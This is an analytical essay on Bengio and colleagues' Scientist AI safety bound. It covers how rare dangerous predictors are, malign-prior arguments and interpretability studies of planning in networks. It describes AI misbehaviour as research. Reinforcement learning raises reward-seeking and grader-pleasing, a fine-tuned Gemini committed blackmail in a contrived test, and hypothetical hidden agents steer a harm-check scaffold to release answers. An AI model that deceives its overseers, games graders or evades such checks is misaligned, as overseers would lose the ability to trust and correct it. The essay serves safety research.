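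*Neural Thickets* (2026) is a reason to be careful with intuitions about rarity. It reports that networks specialised for diverse tasks are dense around the parameters of a pretrained network, and it presents a training method based on random guessing. This finding concerns skill at tasks rather than coordinated harm, and it applies near a trained network rather than at the random initialisation in the theorem. Still, someone who reasoned only from the number of directions would probably have expected such networks to be hard to find by chance.

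There is a separate doubt about C_bad, which Bengio and colleagues argue should be small. They reason that training contains no signal about consequences, so dangerous predictors could gain only from accidental correlations. But networks can reach the same loss by different means. If training tends to reach low loss through general-purpose planning machinery, and networks with that machinery are more likely to steer, then training will raise the dangerous fraction even without a signal about consequences. A ten-variable predictor gains little from planning, so its C_bad could be close to 1 while a large predictor's was enormous. Assuming that C_bad stays small as predictors grow therefore amounts to the premise, in the argument from small to large, that nothing capable of carrying a goal appears along the way.

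### What a small experiment could settle

Bengio and colleagues write that neither factor is directly computable in practice, but they propose a way to refute the claim that R_shell is small:

1. Draw many random initialisations and record their losses.
2. Run training many times independently and record the losses of the trained predictors.
3. Search for dangerous predictors in narrow loss bands, above all in the bands where trained predictors cluster.

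Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would be evidence that R_shell is not small. Certifying that R_shell is small would also require an argument about structure or a calibrated way of sampling from the band.

Sampling is the difficult part because random initialisation almost never produces a network as accurate as a trained one. Drawing random networks therefore gives no estimate of R_shell in the bands that matter. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics, including a form of training with added noise that moves among networks of similar loss instead of settling on one. A deliberate search can show that dangerous predictors exist in a band, but not what fraction of the band they make up.

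Suppose researchers run the protocol on ten-variable predictors, with a toy harm and a toy harm check. They can compute the exact posterior, so they know for certain which predictors are dangerous. If they train 10,000 and none is dangerous, they can be 95% confident that this training procedure produces a dangerous one less than about 3 times in 10,000. This estimates the probability that the theorem limits, but not C_bad or R_shell separately. No feasible number of runs could confirm a figure like 10^-32.

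A bad result would be ambiguous too. If 500 of the 10,000 were dangerous, a defender of the theorem could say that the predictors were too small for danger to be rare, as in the first row of the table above. The theory allows small predictors to be dangerous even if large ones are safe. The result would carry over to large predictors only if the researchers could show what caused it and that this cause does not fade as d_B grows.

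Small networks are therefore probably more useful for measuring the quantities in the exponent than for counting dangerous predictors. Researchers could train predictors with six, eight, ten and twelve variables and record what share of the total error falls in the harmful directions. If that share keeps falling in step with m_H / d_B, the assumption of an even spread gains support, and if it levels off, the exponent will eventually stop growing. Researchers could see either result long before any predictor was dangerous, when a count of dangerous predictors would still be zero.

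Bengio and colleagues propose a similar diagnostic for K_B(t). Within a band, a tester checks whether gradients, curvature or the optimiser's state predict which networks belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. Accurate predictions would mean that training could find the dangerous predictors by accident. The check could be run at several sizes, including fairly large ones, because it requires only a stand-in, not a complete list of answers. However, the stand-in would have to resemble real steering, which is already a difficulty with planted goals.

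### The result for unlimited compute

Bengio and colleagues provide a simpler fallback for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. As training compute grows without limit, the predictor's answers approach those of the exact posterior, so the risk from deploying the predictor approaches the risk from deploying the exact posterior behind the same harm check. If the posterior's risk is no higher than A_safe, the trained predictor is safe in the limit. This result requires no assumption about rarity or what training favours.

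The guarantee does need the predictor to become accurate and the exact posterior to be safe to deploy. Bengio and colleagues address accuracy by assuming that the share of deployment questions with a noticeable error shrinks towards zero. With any finite amount of compute, some rare questions may still get badly overconfident answers, and the result gives no rate at which such answers disappear.

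The harm check alone does not establish that the exact posterior is safe, because the check is applied to one answer at a time, while A_safe applies to the whole deployment. If a thousand answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add up, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must verify or assume that harm does not accumulate in this way, and they suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers.

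The fallback also comes closest to being true for small predictors. A laboratory can train a ten-variable predictor until every answer is correct to several decimal places. The posterior over open-ended theories of the world is much harder to approximate, so a frontier-scale predictor may stay far from it even with vastly more compute. The bound with C_bad and R_shell is meant to cover predictors that have not yet reached the posterior. Without it, the guarantee does not apply to the predictors that people will actually use.

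### Objections and replies

One objection is that accuracy is itself a goal, which a capable system might pursue by changing the world. Bengio and colleagues answer that the predictor trains on a fixed set of data. Changing the world after deployment cannot lower the loss on that data, so training never rewards it. Developers may later add the observed effects of deployment to the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary records.

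The reply is convincing for a single training run. The rule is harder to keep over several generations of predictors, because a developer will naturally build on whichever one was most useful to its customers. The developer is then selecting predictors by their consequences, even though this selection happens outside the training code.

Another worry is that the network may contain knowledge that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor has to reason through statements in ordinary language and assign them probabilities that affect the answer, so a false rationale would create inconsistencies that training penalises. They accept that this covers only knowledge the network can express in words. They also argue that their bound does not require a full solution to ELK, since hidden knowledge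 could do harm only through the same coordinated errors. That argument depends entirely on the claim that such errors are rare.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that critics expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice. They also worry that frontier capabilities are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that the Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that the new design need not cost more, that developers could build it iteratively, and that it might be more capable as well as more honest.

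The objection about practice applies to the theorem's weak points, because every step of the proof is sound but the size of the numbers that go into it is uncertain. The timing objection also matters for extrapolation. A developer in a hurry would have less time for experiments at intermediate sizes, so there would be a larger gap in size between the last predictor it had checked and the one it deployed.

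### How traits spread when training rewards outcomes

The theorem relies on dangerous predictors starting out rare and staying rare. Starting out rare offers much less protection in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its outputs. Suppose one in a million of a model's reasoning samples involves working out what the grader will reward, and each training step multiplies the odds of such reasoning by 1.05. After about 280 steps, half the samples would contain it.

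*Physics of RL*, a post analysing a mathematical toy model, reaches a similar conclusion about variety in training. Reward-seeking raises reward in every environment, whereas a trick specific to one environment raises it only there. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it is initially. On a log-log plot of variety against reward-seeking's initial frequency, the boundary of the region where it dominates is roughly a straight line.

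Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, formalizes such reasoning in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They aim to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the root cause.

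Experiments on real models indicate that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how far a model's behaviour shifts towards what it believes its grader prefers. A model late in training was far more sensitive to the grader than the same model earlier in the run. The average shift in the grader's favour was 86% in a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward, compared with 33% in the unmodified model.

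By the same arithmetic, if something in the Scientist AI's training raised the odds of a dangerous predictor by 5% a step, K_B(t) would grow by about 0.05 a step and cancel the 72.2 in the worked case after roughly 1,500 steps. Consequence-invariance removes the most obvious source of such an increase, but nobody appears to have measured whether other sources remain in a network trained to approximate a posterior.

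The nearest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers without any reward. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers permits unlimited drift in the language of a model's written reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning does not. This supports the general idea that removing a reward for outcomes prevents some kinds of change in a network, but the proof covers only strange wording, not whether the network steers toward outcomes.

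Supervised fine-tuning can still pass on unwanted traits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had only this kind of training and committed blackmail in a contrived test. They traced the blackmail largely to the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. So a trait can spread without being rewarded, and through examples that a filter would not easily identify.

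The Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this route by training on attributed claims and not starting from a pretrained language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments that do start from one could still give evidence of the method's advantages, and they would need much less compute at large scale. But a language model has already learned to imitate people with goals, so dangerous predictors may be far more common near it than among random networks. The results would then be weak evidence about R_shell, which the theorem defines at random initialisation.

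## Larger hypothesis spaces and hypotheses that contain agents

The bound with C_bad and R_shell measures danger using the exact posterior, so it gives no protection if the posterior is wrong about a harm. A posterior over ten variables can be wrong, but none of its hypotheses contains an agent that could deliberately make it wrong. A large predictor can weigh richer hypotheses, including some in which a reasoning agent produces the data.

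What the hypotheses can express matters more here than how many there are. Picking one of the 4.2 × 10^18 arrow diagrams on ten variables takes 62 bits, but ten yes-or-no variables are too few to represent a memory or a plan. Conway's Game of Life, by contrast, is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) reports that programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. With the right starting pattern, the grid can carry out any computation that a computer can. A large enough arrow diagram could also imitate a computer's circuits, but it would have to list every gate, whereas a program can apply one rule a trillion times.

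The Scientist AI uses the richer kind of hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues allow causal models of any length, weighted by a prior that favours short ones.

### Christiano's argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a danger in such priors in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, covers all programs and gives one that is L bits long a weight of about 2^-L. It comes with a strong guarantee, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates: if any computable process generates the data, the predictions become accurate after enough observations. Christiano's argument has three premises:

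1. Some short programs contain agents. A program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve there.
2. These agents could predict our data well. They might work out that their universe is simple, so that programs which read bits from it have a noticeable weight in other people's priors. They could then simulate the civilisations that use such priors and write out what those civilisations' sensors will record.
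3. The agents could answer wrongly where it matters. Once their program had gained weight by being right, they could change its output just before an important decision.

Xu guesses that the first premise needs about 16 bytes to cover the Game of Life, a starting pattern and a rule for reading off one cell, and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. Nobody has shown that such a small pattern leads to intelligent life.

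Xu argues that a program which is right a million times and then wrong doesn't need more code than one which is always right just to specify the switch. The program contains only the laws of a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe decide when to lie.

Christiano's argument challenges an assumption behind the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues posit that mechanisms able to support a difficult harmful plan take up little of the model space, because most mechanisms don't encode the coordination such a plan needs. In Christiano's argument, no one encodes the coordination. The programs he describes could be a tiny share of all programs and still have most of the weight if they are short enough.

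### Counting the bits

Whether they are short enough depends on how their length compares with that of a direct hypothesis, as *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains. Suppose the data come from a sensor on Earth. The direct hypothesis simulates our universe and finds the sensor in it. The agent hypothesis simulates another universe, whose inhabitants choose which universe and which sensor to imitate. Their choice adds bits too, because if they imitate many sensors, only a fraction of the program's weight goes to ours.

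The agent hypothesis therefore needs everything the direct one needs, plus a second universe, but it may need fewer bits to locate the sensor. The universal prior does not account for the fact that a predictor has to run somewhere, so the direct program must pick out the sensor from all locations in the universe, including the insides of stars. The agents would look only at places where somebody is about to make an important decision.

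The 130 bits in this table are Xu's 16 bytes, rounded, and the other numbers are invented:

| Part of the description | Direct | Agents, saving 100 bits | Agents, saving 200 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' universe and a way to read bits from it | – | 130 | 130 |
| The chance that they attempt this (1 in 1,000) | – | 10 | 10 |
| Our universe | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| The sensor | 350 | 250 | 150 |
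| Total bits | 650 | 690 | 590 |
| Weight compared with the direct hypothesis | 1 | 10^-12 | 10^18 |

The agent hypothesis outweighs the direct one if the saving is more than 140 bits. Because weight falls exponentially with length, one of the two will usually have nearly all the weight.

Xu quantifies only part of the saving. The agents might care about between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and about one decision in a thousand within them, which would save 30 to 40 bits. The other 100 or so would have to come from ignoring uninhabited places. That isn't absurd, since it takes about 270 bits to pick one cubic metre out of the observable universe. But if "intelligence" had a short description, the direct program could use it to find the sensor in just as few bits. Wyeth's version of the argument therefore requires a world where intelligence is hard to describe but evolves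 easily from simple laws.

The agents must also predict extremely well. If they assigned 90% probability to outcomes to which the direct hypothesis assigned 99%, they would lose about 0.14 bits relative to it per observation, and a 60-bit lead would be gone after about 440 observations.

### A penalty on running time

Simulating a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours takes an enormous amount of computation, which the universal prior ignores. A speed prior gives slow programs less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse one that divides a program's weight by its running time:

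weight = 2^-L / t, so that a program of L bits that runs for t steps has an effective length of L + log2 t.

Suppose the direct program in the table runs for 10^120 steps and the agents' program, with the 200-bit saving, runs for 10^140. Counting runtime adds 399 bits to the first and 465 to the second, for totals of 1,049 and 1,055, so the direct program is now ahead by about 6 bits. If the agents' program needed only 10^130 steps, it would still be ahead by 27 bits.

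This penalty is mild. Running a thousand times longer adds only ten bits, and even simulating the whole universe adds only about 50 bytes. A fast statistical model of the sensor that was 1,000 bits longer than the direct program would still have negligible weight compared with it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's older speed prior is worse in this respect, since its weights are roughly 2^-2L / t, which counts length twice. The agents' lead before the time penalty therefore doubles from 60 bits to 120, and they could run about 10^36 times longer than the direct program before losing that lead.

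Speed priors also take a lot of computation to use. Filan and colleagues proved that a predictor using their prior learns well when the data come from a process that a computer can estimate efficiently. But their best method for computing the prior takes doubly exponential time, and they proved that no polynomial-time method exists.

A strict limit on running time is simpler. One commenter under Wyeth's essay proposes giving weight only to programs of at most N bits that finish within T steps. Any realistic T rules out the agents' universe, but another commenter notes that it also rules out a full simulation of our own. That leaves approximations, like most of science, and a fast approximation can still contain a reasoner. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that a fast program may work by running a search, and that keeping the search short may mean accepting the first thing it finds,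 even something so slow and inefficient that it could contain a goal.

The limited version still guarantees that its total excess error, measured in bits, is at most the length of the best program within the limits. But the guarantee doesn't limit when the errors occur. If the best program is 650 bits long, the guarantee allows the predictor to assign a one-in-a-million chance to something that then happens on 32 occasions. A program with a goal could save its errors for those occasions or, as one of the commenters points out, put them in answers about options that nobody is likely to choose and nobody can later check.

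The Scientist AI's harm check compares releasing an answer with withholding it, so one of the options it evaluates will not happen. Its training data are also fixed, so a wrong answer after release does not count against a hypothesis until the next training run.

### Does any of this apply to a bounded learner?

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the argument is coherent even in theory. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) argues that no program can compute the universal prior, so agents inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone who uses a computable substitute, but if that substitute runs the agents' own program, the agents would be simulating themselves. The simulation would always run slower than their own lives, so it would reach the moment when someone reads their output only after that moment had passed.

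A reply in the comments compares the agents to one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess what makes the government trust one adviser over another without building a copy of the government. The agents need to predict more efficiently than the predictor they are trying to influence. The commenter concedes that the agents couldn't do this if the predictor already used its computation as well as possible. Real learning algorithms are not that efficient, and it's unclear whether larger ones come closer.

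Another dispute is about whether the agents could know which part of their universe the program reads. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* describes a hypothetical machine with 80 output instructions that could each take three forms. The agents can't observe any of them, so they face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of ignorance. Christiano answers that they can write the same message in many places and ignore the places they can't control. He adds that very few output rules would read from one particular camera on Earth, and he believes that far more would read something an advanced civilisation could control. Ignorance about the output affects both hypotheses, but how much it counts against each one depends on constants that nobody can calculate.

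Those constants also depend on the language the programs are written in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses this as one of two well-known problems with the universal prior, the other being that it isn't computable. Versions of the prior that use different languages converge with enough data, but they can still disagree on questions the data leave open. Specifying a rain gauge in Montreal may take hundreds of bits in a language with no concept of a city, but only a short phrase in English. The Scientist AI's models can use natural language, so direct hypotheses about human affairs may take far fewer bits than in the table.

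In a review under Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, argues that the problem is more general. She thinks it needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to work out what civilisations in other universes would tend to want. A neural network could meet these conditions by reasoning about such civilisations in general terms, without simulating anything, as an economist can predict a price without simulating the buyers. She warns that relying on a system being too weak to do this is "not robust to scale".

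The Scientist AI may avoid her second condition. Its designers model which statements get into the dataset separately from which statements are true, so its hypotheses describe the world and not just a stream of observations. If this meant that neither hypothesis in the table needed bits to locate the sensor, the hypothesis with agents would no longer save any bits there, and the direct hypothesis would be ahead by 140 bits. Nobody has worked this out for the actual design, and a model built up from physics would still have to locate Montreal.

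Wyeth, who used to reject Christiano's argument, now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. That position is reasonable, since many things have to go right for the agents to succeed. It is less reassuring about a learned predictor, because nobody has written down its implicit prior.

### A bad target and a bad approximation

If agent hypotheses did gain weight, the posterior that the network is trained to match would itself give the wrong answer, and the network's answers would get worse as it matched the posterior more closely. This differs from a network that approximates a sound posterior badly, where more training should help and the error at least shows up in the training loss.

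Most small-scale tests check only for bad approximations. If the exact posterior is itself unsafe, a network that matches it perfectly will still pass a comparison with it. The fallback guarantee for unlimited compute also fails in this case, because it assumes that the exact posterior is safe to deploy.

Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry about the target in Appendix C.3 of their paper. They argue that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because conditioning on data gives it no objective over its own outputs. If a malicious agent became the leading explanation of the data, testers could discover this by asking the predictor to explain the data. The scaffold would also withhold answers, since a hypothesis that models the agent correctly gives the agent's harms a high probability. On this account, the remaining worry is a process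 hidden in the weights that departs from the posterior and so approximates it badly.

The reply works well when the agent is part of the world that the hypothesis describes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives an example. If someone asks a predictor what a full solution to AI alignment published next year would look like, it may infer that the most likely author is a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers. An imitator would produce the manipulative text. The Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability of harm if people act on the text, and the hypothesis that a deceptive AI wrote it would rightly raise that estimate.

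Christiano's agents are different because they are outside the world they describe. Their program outputs a history of our world, and if they want us to release an answer, they will write a history in which releasing it does no harm. A predictor that relies on this hypothesis therefore forecasts no harm, and the harm happens only in the real world, when somebody trusts the forecast.

Suppose the direct hypothesis gives a 10% chance of harm if the scaffold releases an answer and 1% if it doesn't, and the scaffold withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of harm. Every hypothesis agrees on the 1%. A "visible" agent hypothesis gives a 90% chance of harm after release, and a "silent" one gives 1%:

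| Weight of the agent hypothesis | Chance of harm if released | Odds of harm compared with withholding | Scaffold's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11 times | Withholds |
| 60%, visible | 58% | 137 times | Withholds |
| 60%, silent | 4.6% | 4.8 times | Withholds |
| 95%, silent | 1.5% | 1.5 times | Releases |

The visible agent makes the scaffold more careful, as predicted in Appendix C.3, while the silent agent makes it less careful. The scaffold releases the answer only when the silent agent's hypothesis has about 89% of the weight. This gives some protection against a hypothesis with little weight, but an advantage of about 3 bits over the direct hypothesis is enough to reach 89%.

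Asking for explanations may not expose the silent agent either. The program that contains it consists of a few simple laws and a rule for reading off bits, and neither refers to an agent. The predictor can assess only statements about our world, where the agents have arranged for everything to look normal. A tester could ask how much weight a particular program has, but would need to know which program to ask about, and would have to run it or reason about it at length to discover that it contains agents.

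A predictor could also have goals even though a posterior has no objective of its own. If a silent agent hypothesis had most of the posterior weight, something would be selecting the predictor's answers for their effects. This could happen even if no step of training depended on consequences.

### What tests in small hypothesis spaces can show

A passing result on ten-variable networks is evidence about how closely a predictor approximates the posterior, but not about whether the posterior over a larger hypothesis space is a bad target. The networks would pass equally often whether or not, in the larger space, simplicity favours hypotheses that contain agents, so testing more of them would not settle that question. Answering it requires a larger hypothesis space that is still small enough for a tester to know the exact posterior.

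Enumerating every program is practical only at very short lengths. There are about 2 billion programs of up to 30 bits, and a hundred processor cores that each executed a billion steps a second could run all of them for a million steps in about six hours. At 80 bits, the bottom of Xu's range for a universe with agents, the same job would take more than 700 billion years. Enumeration could still show how often the best short predictors use some kind of search, and whether the gap in length between the search programs and the best direct programs shrinks as the data get richer. Researchers could track that gap across several sizes of hypothesis space, long before it reached zero.

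Researchers could also build a toy world with a few thousand ordinary models and add an agent hypothesis, in which a small planner writes the data. The planner would match every training record and then give whatever answer to the harm question made the scaffold release. Because the researchers would set the agent hypothesis's description length, they would know its exact posterior weight and could make it 1%, 50% or 99%.

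If a trained network followed the posterior in all three cases, the approximation would be good, and the problem in the 99% case would be the target itself. If the planner influenced the network's answers more than its weight justified, the approximation would be bad. The planner might also have less influence than its weight justified, because a small network can't work out the planner's answers. The small network would then be safer than its target, but that safety could disappear in a larger network that could do the planner's reasoning. Running the experiment at several network sizes, with the hypotheses held fixed, would show whether it does.

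Researchers could use the same set-up to test the claim about explanations. They could ask the network to explain its data, once with a planner that the available statements can describe and once with one that they can't.

Researchers could also vary the description language. Xu suggests choosing the version of the prior unpredictably, so that agents could not tell which one to aim at. In the toy world, researchers could train one network for each of several languages and compare the answers to the harm question. If the answers differed widely, the choice of language rather than the data would be determining them, and a scaffold could withhold the answer on that basis.

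## Computation that appears as networks grow

Premise 3 of the argument from small networks to large ones is that no computation that could support a goal appears between the two scales. Planning is the most obvious candidate, because a network that steered towards an outcome would probably have to represent that outcome and work out which answers lead to it. Researchers have looked for planning inside networks of several sizes.

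### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in Qwen-3, a family of open language models. A language model writes one token at a time, so planning means that it is already working towards a later word. They call this latent planning, and they count an internal representation as a plan only if it meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later than the next token.
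2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write text before that word that prepares for it.

Earlier studies mostly relied on probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. If a probe could predict a later word, researchers took this as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass that test without planning.

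In their main task, the model continues a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" before it gets to "accountant". They gave such sentences to models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and recorded how often each model wrote the right article:

| Model size | Correct when the answer is "a" | Correct when the answer is "an" | Planning features active in "an" sentences |
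|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Over 80% | Never | Seldom any |
| 4B and 8B | Over 80% | Sometimes, and more often with size | Far fewer when the model fails than when it succeeds |
| 14B | Over 80% | Over 80% | Many, whether it succeeds or fails |

The smaller models failed even though they could compute what came next. In a similar task that required choosing between "is" and "are", models below 14B parameters could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

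The last column comes from examining the models' internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's activity as a long list of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, but the features leave some of the computation unexplained. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they fed into other features that make "an" more likely.

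To test whether these features caused the choice, the researchers switched them off in sentences where a model had succeeded and multiplied them by five in sentences where it had failed. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models write by default. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help. When the researchers amplified the planning features but froze all the others, most of the benefit disappeared. The "accountant" features therefore work largely through intermediate steps, rather than just happening to push towards "an".

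Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models. These models often got "an" wrong, so a tester who saw only their answers might have concluded that they couldn't plan. But they already had the mechanism, and strengthening its activity was enough to make it work. In this case, studying the internals revealed the ability in smaller models than those that showed it reliably in their answers. A tester could also have anticipated the ability from behaviour, since the success rate rose smoothly from 4B to 14B, but only by thinking of this task and trying it at several sizes.

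The plans were also short. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets to complete, and the 14B model found a true rhyme about 60% of the time. When they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and amplified those for another, the larger models ended the line with the new sound in up to 40% of cases, which is forward planning. But the words before the rhyme did little to prepare for it. With the new sound amplified, a model was about as likely to end on it after its original wording as after the wording it had written under the intervention. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. Given a line ending in "grab it", that model settled on "rabbit" and wrote a line about hunger leading up to it.

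Planning may appear late because it is hard to learn, so a network learns it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce its loss. Ordinary training may also weaken the pressure to plan. If a model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own earlier choices, so it may encourage planning more strongly. An inference network trained on fixed data would be under less pressure to plan.

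### Plans that a network holds but does not use

Probes can find a plan that has no effect on the output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what probes find with what affects the output, using rhyming couplets in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes to read the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They then replaced that activity with activity from a prompt whose first line ended in a different sound, such as "fear" instead of "fright". If the model was using a plan stored at the line break, the second line should have switched to the new rhyme. They also made this replacement at the last word of the first line, where the model can look up what to rhyme with.

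| Model | Switched rhyme after a replacement at the last word | Switched rhyme after a replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes found a clear signal at the line break in every Gemma model and in the largest model of each other family. At least six models therefore had a readable plan there, but only Gemma-3 27B used it. A laboratory that assumed every readable plan was in use would have been wrong about at least five models.

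The Gemma results also show the risk of extrapolating from one model size to another. The 1B, 4B and 12B models had almost no effect at the line break and no sign of a trend, so someone who had tested only those would have been wrong about the 27B model. The effect doesn't appear in every larger model either, since Llama-3 70B doesn't show it. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts and one kind of task, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 0% and 67% is much too large to be noise. They do not know why Gemma-3 27B differs from the other models.

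They traced most of the effect to five attention heads. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect, but replacing the relevant output of all five recovered about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Testing components one at a time would have missed the mechanism.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The existing network most similar to an inference network may be the one inside Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. One part of the network, the policy, takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. It is trained to match how often the search visits each move, so it learns to predict the result of a slow calculation quickly. An inference network does much the same for Bayesian inference.

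Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a chess network's policy without search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the policy solved and a weaker version did not. In each, they replaced the network's activity on one square with its activity from a slightly altered board. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one layer cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. For the most influential square with no special role in the puzzle, the average reduction was 0.55. A probe of the network's activity also predicted the second move with 92% accuracy.

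The network has only 109 million parameters, and nobody had programmed it to look ahead. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it does so in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and evidence that the network weighs alternative lines of play. The mechanism also varied with the kind of position. One attention head mattered a great deal when the opponent would capture the piece that had just moved, and much less otherwise, so testing only one kind of puzzle could easily have given a misleading picture of the network.

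Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then showed that the network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. They checked which move it would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the last. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" using nearly the same criteria that gave 23,601 solved ones. The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles, and probes could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved ones.

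The last layers were overriding the solution in favour of safer play. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity near the end to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change added 519 correct solutions and lost 129.

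These results make it risky to infer a network's behaviour from a mechanism inside it, and just as risky to infer from its behaviour that a mechanism is absent. A researcher who found the look-ahead and predicted that the network would play the winning move would have been wrong thousands of times, because the network often failed to play a checkmate that it had already computed. A predictor could likewise contain a computation that favours some outcome while later layers stop it from affecting the answers. The answers would be harmless while this override lasted, but further training or a larger network might weaken the override.

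The forgotten puzzles are also relevant to the theorem of Bengio and colleagues, whose limit on dangerous predictors is strongest when errors occur equally often in all directions. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search on these puzzles and found that the training target would have put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The errors therefore come from the network, not its objective, and most are too cautious, so one adjustment corrects the majority. Puzzles over-represent positions where caution is a mistake, so errors in ordinary games are probably more varied. Even so, this network approximates a slow calculation and makes thousands of errors with a shared cause.

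### Sudden jumps and how to measure them

The success rate for "an" rose smoothly with size, while Gemma's use of a stored rhyme appeared abruptly between 12B and 27B. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often abilities appear suddenly. That year, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, a definition that *Emergence* (2025) quotes. They reported that on many tasks, models scored no better than chance up to some size and then improved rapidly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. It also notes that Ganguli and colleagues worried that dangerous abilities could appear in the same way.

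Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from the scoring. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a score that counts only exact answers can jump while the probabilities behind it improve smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, and the errors are independent, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%.

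Later work found that the choice of score explains some of the jumps but not all of them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who compared models by training loss instead of size. They concluded that some sharp improvements come when a model's loss falls below a critical level, and not only from the choice of score. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in their survey of research on the internal workings of networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that sharp changes also appear in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

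It helps to ask separately whether the score, the mechanism, and the network's use of the mechanism each jumped. In the ten-token example, only the score jumped.

Induction heads are an example of a mechanism that appears abruptly. These attention heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Barez and colleagues report that in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, these heads formed in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models suddenly became better at using earlier text, but their overall loss showed only a small bump, so a tester who watched only that loss could easily have missed the change.

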